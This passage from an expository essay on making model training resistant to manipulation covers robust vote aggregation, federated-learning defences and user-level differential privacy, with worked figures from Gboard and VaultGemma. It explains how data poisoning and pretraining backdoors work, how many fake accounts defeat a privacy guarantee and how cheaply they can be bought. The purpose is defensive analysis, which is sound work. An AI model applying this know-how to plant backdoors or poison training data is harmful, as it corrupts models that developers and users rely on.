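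This matches the general result in Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, where the information lost from each honest rater is at most on the order of *log(n/c)*. They also proved that any method with the same protection has a loss of this order in the worst case. A new rater with real knowledge looks the same as a random guesser until both have rated many items, so the system has to restrict both, and to withstand unlimited fake accounts it would have to ignore everyone.

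### Items that few people rate

The influence limiter works only if Alice later rates the same items. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, instead limit each voter's effect without waiting for later evidence. Their regularised median gives an item the score *z* that minimises

*z² / (2L) + Σ |z − rating|*

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the score towards zero, the neutral value, and ensures that no voter can move it by more than *L*. The table uses an invented scale from −5 to 5, with *L* at 0.1.

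| Ratings of one item | Ordinary median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|
| One 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Ten 5s | 5 | 1 |
| Forty 2s | 2 | 2 |
| Forty 2s and forty-one 5s | 5 | 2 |
| Forty 2s and seventy 5s | 5 | 3 |

If nobody else has rated an item, one attacker can completely control its ordinary median but can barely move its regularised median. The limit applies to each account, though, so 50 fake accounts could still raise an unrated item's score to 5. It also applies equally to honest users, so ten people who are the first to see an excellent film can raise its score only to 1.

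Allouah and colleagues built a complete voting system from this rule. It also adjusts for people who use the scale differently, since one person's 2 may mean the same as another's 4. If voters differ only in how they use the scale, and their ratings overlap enough, the system is certain to recover their shared scores once each item has enough voters. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the formula in their proof gives about 1,280 voters per item when *L* is 0.1 and twice as many when *L* is 0.05, though fewer may be enough in practice.

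In a test with 150 simulated voters and 300 items, setting *L* to 0.1 slightly reduced accuracy when everyone was honest and improved it when some voters were malicious. When voters rated very few items, a simpler median of rescaled ratings worked better. The researchers suspect that no rule with this kind of limit can guarantee to recover the view of a mere majority.

### The cost to honest minorities

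Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In a test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a keyboard model predicted 19.3% of words correctly with ordinary averaging, but only 16.2% with a median-based rule. One likely reason is that 94% of the model's parameters describe individual words, and a device changes only those for words its user has typed. If fewer than half the devices in a round use a word, the median change to its parameters is zero. The median would likewise discard what devices learned about a language that only 5% of users speak, while ordinary averaging would keep a twentieth of it.

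On the image task, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of 2.4 points with the median and none with clipping or the trimmed mean. But overall accuracy can hide a large loss for a few people, just as it can hide a shilling attack.

Other rules give less weight to devices on which the model makes many errors. *FedPCA* (2025) explains that the model has high error rates both on devices with rare data and on devices with wrong labels, so a rule that uses errors to find wrong labels also gives less weight to rare data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites research by Touat and colleagues in which standard robust methods filtered out honest participants with rare data.

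Screening updates by length can have the same fault. In the training method that Sun and colleagues studied, honest devices on which the model performs poorly send longer updates, so length alone can't distinguish their updates from those an attacker has enlarged. Their method, FUSE, rejected at most 9.7% of the updates from the honest devices on which the model performed worst. Under the most damaging attack, accuracy was 4 to 30 percentage points higher with FUSE than with the best rival method.

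FUSE starts with 20 trusted examples of each class, such as each kind of object in a set of photographs. The server works out how each class would change the model, then checks whether a device's update looks like a mixture of those changes, so an honest device with an unusual mixture can pass even if its update is long. FUSE's guarantee assumes that examples of a class look much the same on everyone's device. An update from text in a language missing from the trusted examples might not fit any mixture, and the server could mistake it for an attack, so whoever chooses the examples helps decide whose data count as normal.

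Personalisation is another possible remedy. A method called Ditto gives each device its own version of the model, so unusual users depend less on the average. However, *FedAA* (2024) reports that Ditto collapsed under one attack once more than 20% of devices were malicious.

These experiments divided standard datasets unevenly among simulated devices and did not study real speakers of rare languages or experts who disagree with the majority. Among the rating rules, the regularised median counts three dissenting doctors as three votes, however much they know. The influence limiter would give them more influence if Alice later came to agree with them, but they would lose influence if she shared the popular mistake, even though they were right.

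## Can differential privacy put a ceiling on one user's influence?

Robust averaging limits what a contributor can do in one round of training, but small effects can add up over thousands of rounds. Differential privacy limits a contributor's total effect on the finished model. Computer scientists devised it to keep a published result from revealing whether any one person's data went into it. If nobody can tell from a model whether its developer used your data, your data can't have changed the model much, even if you meant to sabotage it.

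### The definition

Private training includes deliberate randomness, so the same data could produce many different models. Choose any outcome, such as a model that recommends a particular brand. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private at user level if, for any two datasets that differ only in one user's data,

*chance of the outcome with the user ≤ e^ε × chance without the user + δ*

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Here *e* is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which the user can raise the chance, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, often one in a billion or less.

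With ε at 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Suppose that training on everyone else's data has a 1% chance of producing a model that recommends the brand. Adding one user's data can raise that chance to at most about 7.4%, whatever the user writes. If the chance starts at 50%, the limit is looser, at about 93%, because the chance that the model doesn't recommend the brand can fall by at most the same factor, from 50% to about 7%.

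These figures are the chances that a training run goes wrong, not shares of a finished model's answers. But Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) that the limit also applies to averages. If models trained without the attacker's data recommend the brand in an average of 1% of tests, models trained with it can do so in an average of at most 7.4%, ignoring δ. The proof holds even for an attacker who knows all the other data and the training method, but not the random numbers it uses.

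The limit is a multiple of a behaviour's existing chance of occurring, so it is tightest for behaviours that would otherwise almost never occur. Honest text does not counteract a backdoor whose trigger it never contains. But if such a backdoor would arise by accident in one training run in a million, a single user could raise that chance to only about seven in a million.

### Why the limit disappears for groups

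An attacker who controls *k* users' data can move through a chain of datasets, each differing from the last by one user. Every step multiplies the chance by up to e^ε and adds δ, and the later steps multiply the earlier δs too. For a starting chance *p*, the result is at most

*e^(kε) × p + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)*

The table applies this rule with ε at 2 and δ at one in ten billion.

| Users the attacker controls | Largest factor | Multiple of δ | A 1% chance can reach | A one-in-a-million chance can reach |
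|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4% | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 55 | 8.4 | 55% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 22,026 | 3,447 | Over 99.9% | 2.2% |
| 250 | e^500 | About 10^216 | No limit | No limit |

Five accounts are therefore enough that the guarantee no longer limits an outcome that already had a 1% chance. A smaller ε keeps the guarantee useful against more accounts, because the factor depends on the number of accounts multiplied by ε. An attacker who wants to make an outcome ten times as likely needs at least two accounts if ε is 2, and at least 24 if ε is 0.1.

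Some loss of protection is unavoidable, since a model that no group of users could change would learn nothing from its users. An empty guarantee doesn't mean that an attack will work, because the rule covers every possible dataset and outcome, including ones that no real attacker could bring about.

Ma and colleagues tested this on small statistical models with record-level protection. When they altered 10 of 317 training points with ε at 0.1, the factor could be at most 2.7, and the attack achieved little. Altering more points worked better. With the same ε, they altered up to 100 records in a dataset of 310 orthopaedic patients and made the model more likely to classify a cluster of abnormal spines as normal. With 100 records altered, the factor could be as high as 22,026, but all their attacks fell short of the theoretical limit. They couldn't tell whether the limit was too pessimistic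 or their attacks were too weak. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, a 2026 paper, examines the same link between differential privacy and robustness for backdoor attacks.

### One document or one user

A differential privacy guarantee limits a person's influence only if it covers everything that person supplies. Suppose one person writes all 250 documents for the simplest pretraining backdoor. If ε is 2 for each document, the factor is e^500, which is too large to limit anything, but if ε is 2 for each user, the 250 documents count as a single contribution and the factor stays at e^2, or about 7.4.

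Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that most research on language models protects single records rather than users. The stated ε then applies only to a user with one record. For a user with a hundred records, ε is a hundred times larger, so the guarantee is weakest for the people who supply the most data.

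Chua and colleagues compare two ways of protecting users during fine-tuning. One applies the group rule to record-level training. If each user may supply at most ten records, an ε of 0.2 per record gives an ε of 2 per user. The other directly limits the combined effect of each user's records. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), McMahan, Ramage and colleagues rejected the group rule as impractical for a model trained on everything people type, because one user may supply thousands of examples.

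### Training with a limit on each user

McMahan and colleagues instead built the limit into training. They used Reddit posts, which come with an author's name, and took 1,600 tokens from each of 763,430 users. In one of their settings, a round of training works like this:

1. The server selects users at random, about 1,250 on average.
2. It trains a copy of the model on each selected user's posts and records the resulting change.
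3. It clips each change to a maximum length of 15.
4. It adds up the clipped changes and divides by 1,250, so one user can move the average by at most 15/1,250, or 0.012.
5. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.012 to each of the model's 1.35 million parameters.
6. An accounting program updates ε for all the rounds so far.

With clipping alone, one user would still shift the model by a small but certain amount. Adding noise limits how much that user can change the probability of ending up with any particular model, because the same model could have come from a run without them. Randomly selecting users for each round also helps, since nobody knows which rounds included that user.

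The table shows how much this reduces accuracy, measured after 5,000 rounds as how often the model's first guess at the next word was correct. The last column is calculated from the definition, using the reported ε and a δ of one in a billion.

| Users in the dataset | Users per round | ε | Accuracy | A 1% chance can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 763,430 | 100 | No protection | 17.6% | |
| 763,430 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 17.5% | 99% |
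| 763,430 | 1,667 | 2.3 | 17.0% | 10% |
| 763,430 | 1,250 | 2.0 | 16.3% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 5,000 | 1.2 | 17.5% | 3.2% |
| 100 million | 1,250 | 0.99 | 16.3% | 2.7% |

McMahan and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the private models from smaller runs that had the same noise but only 100 users per round. They calculated ε for 100 million users without training on a dataset of that size.

The most accurate private model performed almost as well as one trained without privacy, but with 763,430 users its limit on one user's influence is nearly useless. With 100 million users, the same settings give a good limit because the server selects each person far less often. This protection still requires a lot of computation, since using 5,000 users per round instead of 100 took about 60 times as much to reach the same accuracy.

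Small services can't simply add the same noise to smaller rounds. With 100 users per round and a clipping length of 20, one user could move the average by 0.2, and noise of that size destroyed the model's accuracy. The researchers also worried that noise would push models towards common words, but they found little sign of this until the noise was strong enough to harm the model as a whole. They did not test how well the model served people with unusual vocabularies.

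### Google's keyboard

Google uses this kind of protection in Gboard, its phone keyboard, whose models suggest and correct words. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty models that Google trained with differential privacy and released, with ε between 4.49 and 13.69 and δ at one in ten billion. An updated version of *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports that Google had replaced all of Gboard's federated language models with differentially private ones by May 2025.

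Taken alone, those values of ε are discouraging. An ε of 4.49 lets a 1% chance rise to 89%, and an ε of 13.69 lets it rise to nearly 100%. But one pair of ε and δ describes the noise crudely, and asking for a tiny δ makes ε large. Google also reports ρ (rho), from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which describes the noise more fully. Gboard's noise follows a bell curve, and in the worst case one device shifts that curve by √(2ρ) standard deviations. A chance *p* can then rise to at most

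*Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + √(2ρ))*

where *Φ(x)* is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, and *Φ⁻¹* reverses that calculation. Five devices shift the curve five times as far. Applying the formula to Google's figures gives much lower limits for one device:

| Gboard model | ρ | A 1% chance can reach, one device | Five devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| US English, 2023, strongest guarantee | 0.25 | 5% | 89% |
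| Portuguese in Portugal, 2023 | 1.86 | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| English, earlier production model | 0.641 | 12% | Over 99.9% |
| English, 2026 system | 0.215 | 5% | 83% |

The number of users explains much of the difference between languages. Xu and colleagues trained with at least 6,500 devices per round. With about a million devices in total, some must take part again within 153 rounds, and each time a device returns, it can influence the model again. The Portuguese model had an estimated 830,000 devices, and each took part up to eight times in 530 rounds. In the US English model with the strongest guarantee, no device took part more than twice.

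The loss in quality was small. In live tests, users picked that US English model's suggestions 0.3% less often than those of the earlier non-private model, though the new model's predictions were 0.15% more accurate. In five European languages, private models did clearly better than their predecessors, but the predecessors were a simpler type of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate privacy's effect on quality.

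### Tampered phones and public text

Xu and colleagues state that the Gboard guarantee covers only devices that follow the rules. Each phone clips its own update and uses its own timer to decide when it may take part again. An attacker who types misleading text on an ordinary phone is subject to both limits, but one who alters the software could ignore them. That would not weaken anyone else's privacy, which is what Google set out to protect, but the ceiling on influence would no longer apply to the attacker.

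A newer design, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), could close much of this gap. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of finished updates, and Google's servers process the data inside trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a computer that run only approved programs and hide the data from the operator. Because the servers compute the updates, a tampered phone could still send false text but could not send an oversized update. The paper presents the design as an improvement in privacy, and this limit on tampering is an inference from how the design works.

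Collecting the data before training also lets the server spread each device's contributions evenly. In one comparison at 5,000 rounds, this cut the maximum number of times a device could take part from eight to three. Daly and colleagues tested an English model from the new system on 3.5 million devices and found no significant change in typing speed or in how often people altered its suggestions. The new model's ρ was a third of the production model's, and training took three weeks instead of two months. So far they have used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, which are far smaller than a chatbot.

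Gboard's guarantee also doesn't cover the public web text on which Google pretrains the models, so it doesn't limit the influence of someone who poisons that text. It doesn't cover the choice of which version to release either, so users in a live test can influence that choice, and the guarantee doesn't limit that influence.

### A private language model

Google used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it released in 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion, which applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each author.

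This doesn't reliably cover even one document. The poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one would occupy at least two sequences, and the factor rises from 7.4 to 55. Google also included some documents up to seven times and counted each repeat separately. Seven copies would occupy at least 14 sequences, which raises the factor to e^28, more than a trillion. The actual noise may protect better than these figures suggest, as it does in Gboard, but the published ε and δ don't establish that.

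The loss in quality is much larger than for a keyboard. The table compares VaultGemma with a non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size and with GPT-2 from 2019. ARC-Easy tests school science, HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most sensible ending to a passage, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. The last column comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which scored factual claims in the models' writing on science topics.

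| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Factual score, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% | 39.1% |

Privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the training data and methods of Gemma 2, an older generation. Still, the large drop in general knowledge is expected, since noise that hides a falsehood planted in only a few documents also tends to hide facts that are just as rare.

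Google's researchers also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text. They took about a million passages, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but some in every non-private Gemma model they tested. This is encouraging, because the training data included repeated documents, which the formal guarantee covers poorly. But a model can learn a backdoor from hundreds of documents together without memorising any one of them.

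### Private training on preferences

Ratings suit user-level protection better than web text does, because they come from accounts. But recent research mostly protects single ratings. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results close to those of ordinary DPO while protecting each preference record, and leaves user-level protection to future work. With an ε of 1 per rating, the guarantee would only stop an attacker with 200 ratings from changing the probability of an outcome by more than a factor of e^200. That limit would be about 2.7 if the same ε covered all of the user's ratings together.

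*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies differential privacy only while training the reward model. The chatbot then learns from that model's scores, and processing them further can't weaken the guarantee. The method protects a record's prompt and answers as well as the verdict, whereas some earlier methods protect only the verdict. This matters for poisoning because an attacker who can insert a trigger into the prompt gains from that as well as from the verdict.

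The protection would be incomplete if the developer also reused the raters' prompts to train the chatbot, because those prompts would reach the chatbot without going through the private reward model. Rando and Tramèr's attack on annotators' labels relied on such reuse.

### The effect on organised groups

Differential privacy can weaken groups that are far too large for the formal ceiling to cover. *Crowding Out The Noise* studies groups that plant a signal in their data when the developer clips each record's effect and adds noise. Clipping limits how much each member's data can change the model, and noise moves the model away from the direction the group agreed on. In experiments on several datasets, private training reduced these groups' influence.

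The theory in *Crowding Out The Noise* measures a group's success by how close the trained model comes to the one the group wants. It assumes that members can adapt their data at every step of training, an advantage that freelancers editing their résumés would not have. Even with this advantage, the success that the theory guarantees falls as privacy gets stronger. A larger group can compensate, so in practice stronger privacy raises the number of members needed but does not make collective action impossible.

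### When nobody knows who wrote the data

User-level protection requires the developer to group data by user. This is a serious problem for pretraining, because web text rarely identifies its author. A developer could treat each website as one user, but that would give Wikipedia's many thousands of writers the same combined influence as a single blogger. It would also do little to stop someone who owns 150 websites or posts comments on 250 sites owned by others.

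A developer could instead apply differential privacy only to data tied to accounts, and train on web text in the ordinary way. This would cap the influence of ratings and conversations but leave the easiest routes open, because anyone can publish a web page. VaultGemma's developers warn that differentially private fine-tuning can create a false sense of security if the pretraining data remain unprotected.

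The objection is much weaker for ratings and conversations, because grouping them by user requires only a random label for each account, not a name. A company that currently removes every link between ratings and users, as Anthropic does, would have to keep these labels until training ended, giving up a little privacy to get the guarantee.

One person can still open several accounts. At the typical price of 50 cents per phone verification, the five accounts that defeat an ε of 2 would cost $2.50. With an ε of 0.1, an attacker would need 20 accounts to reach the factor of 7.4 that one account allows at an ε of 2. But the developer would have to add more noise and would need many more honest users to keep the model useful.
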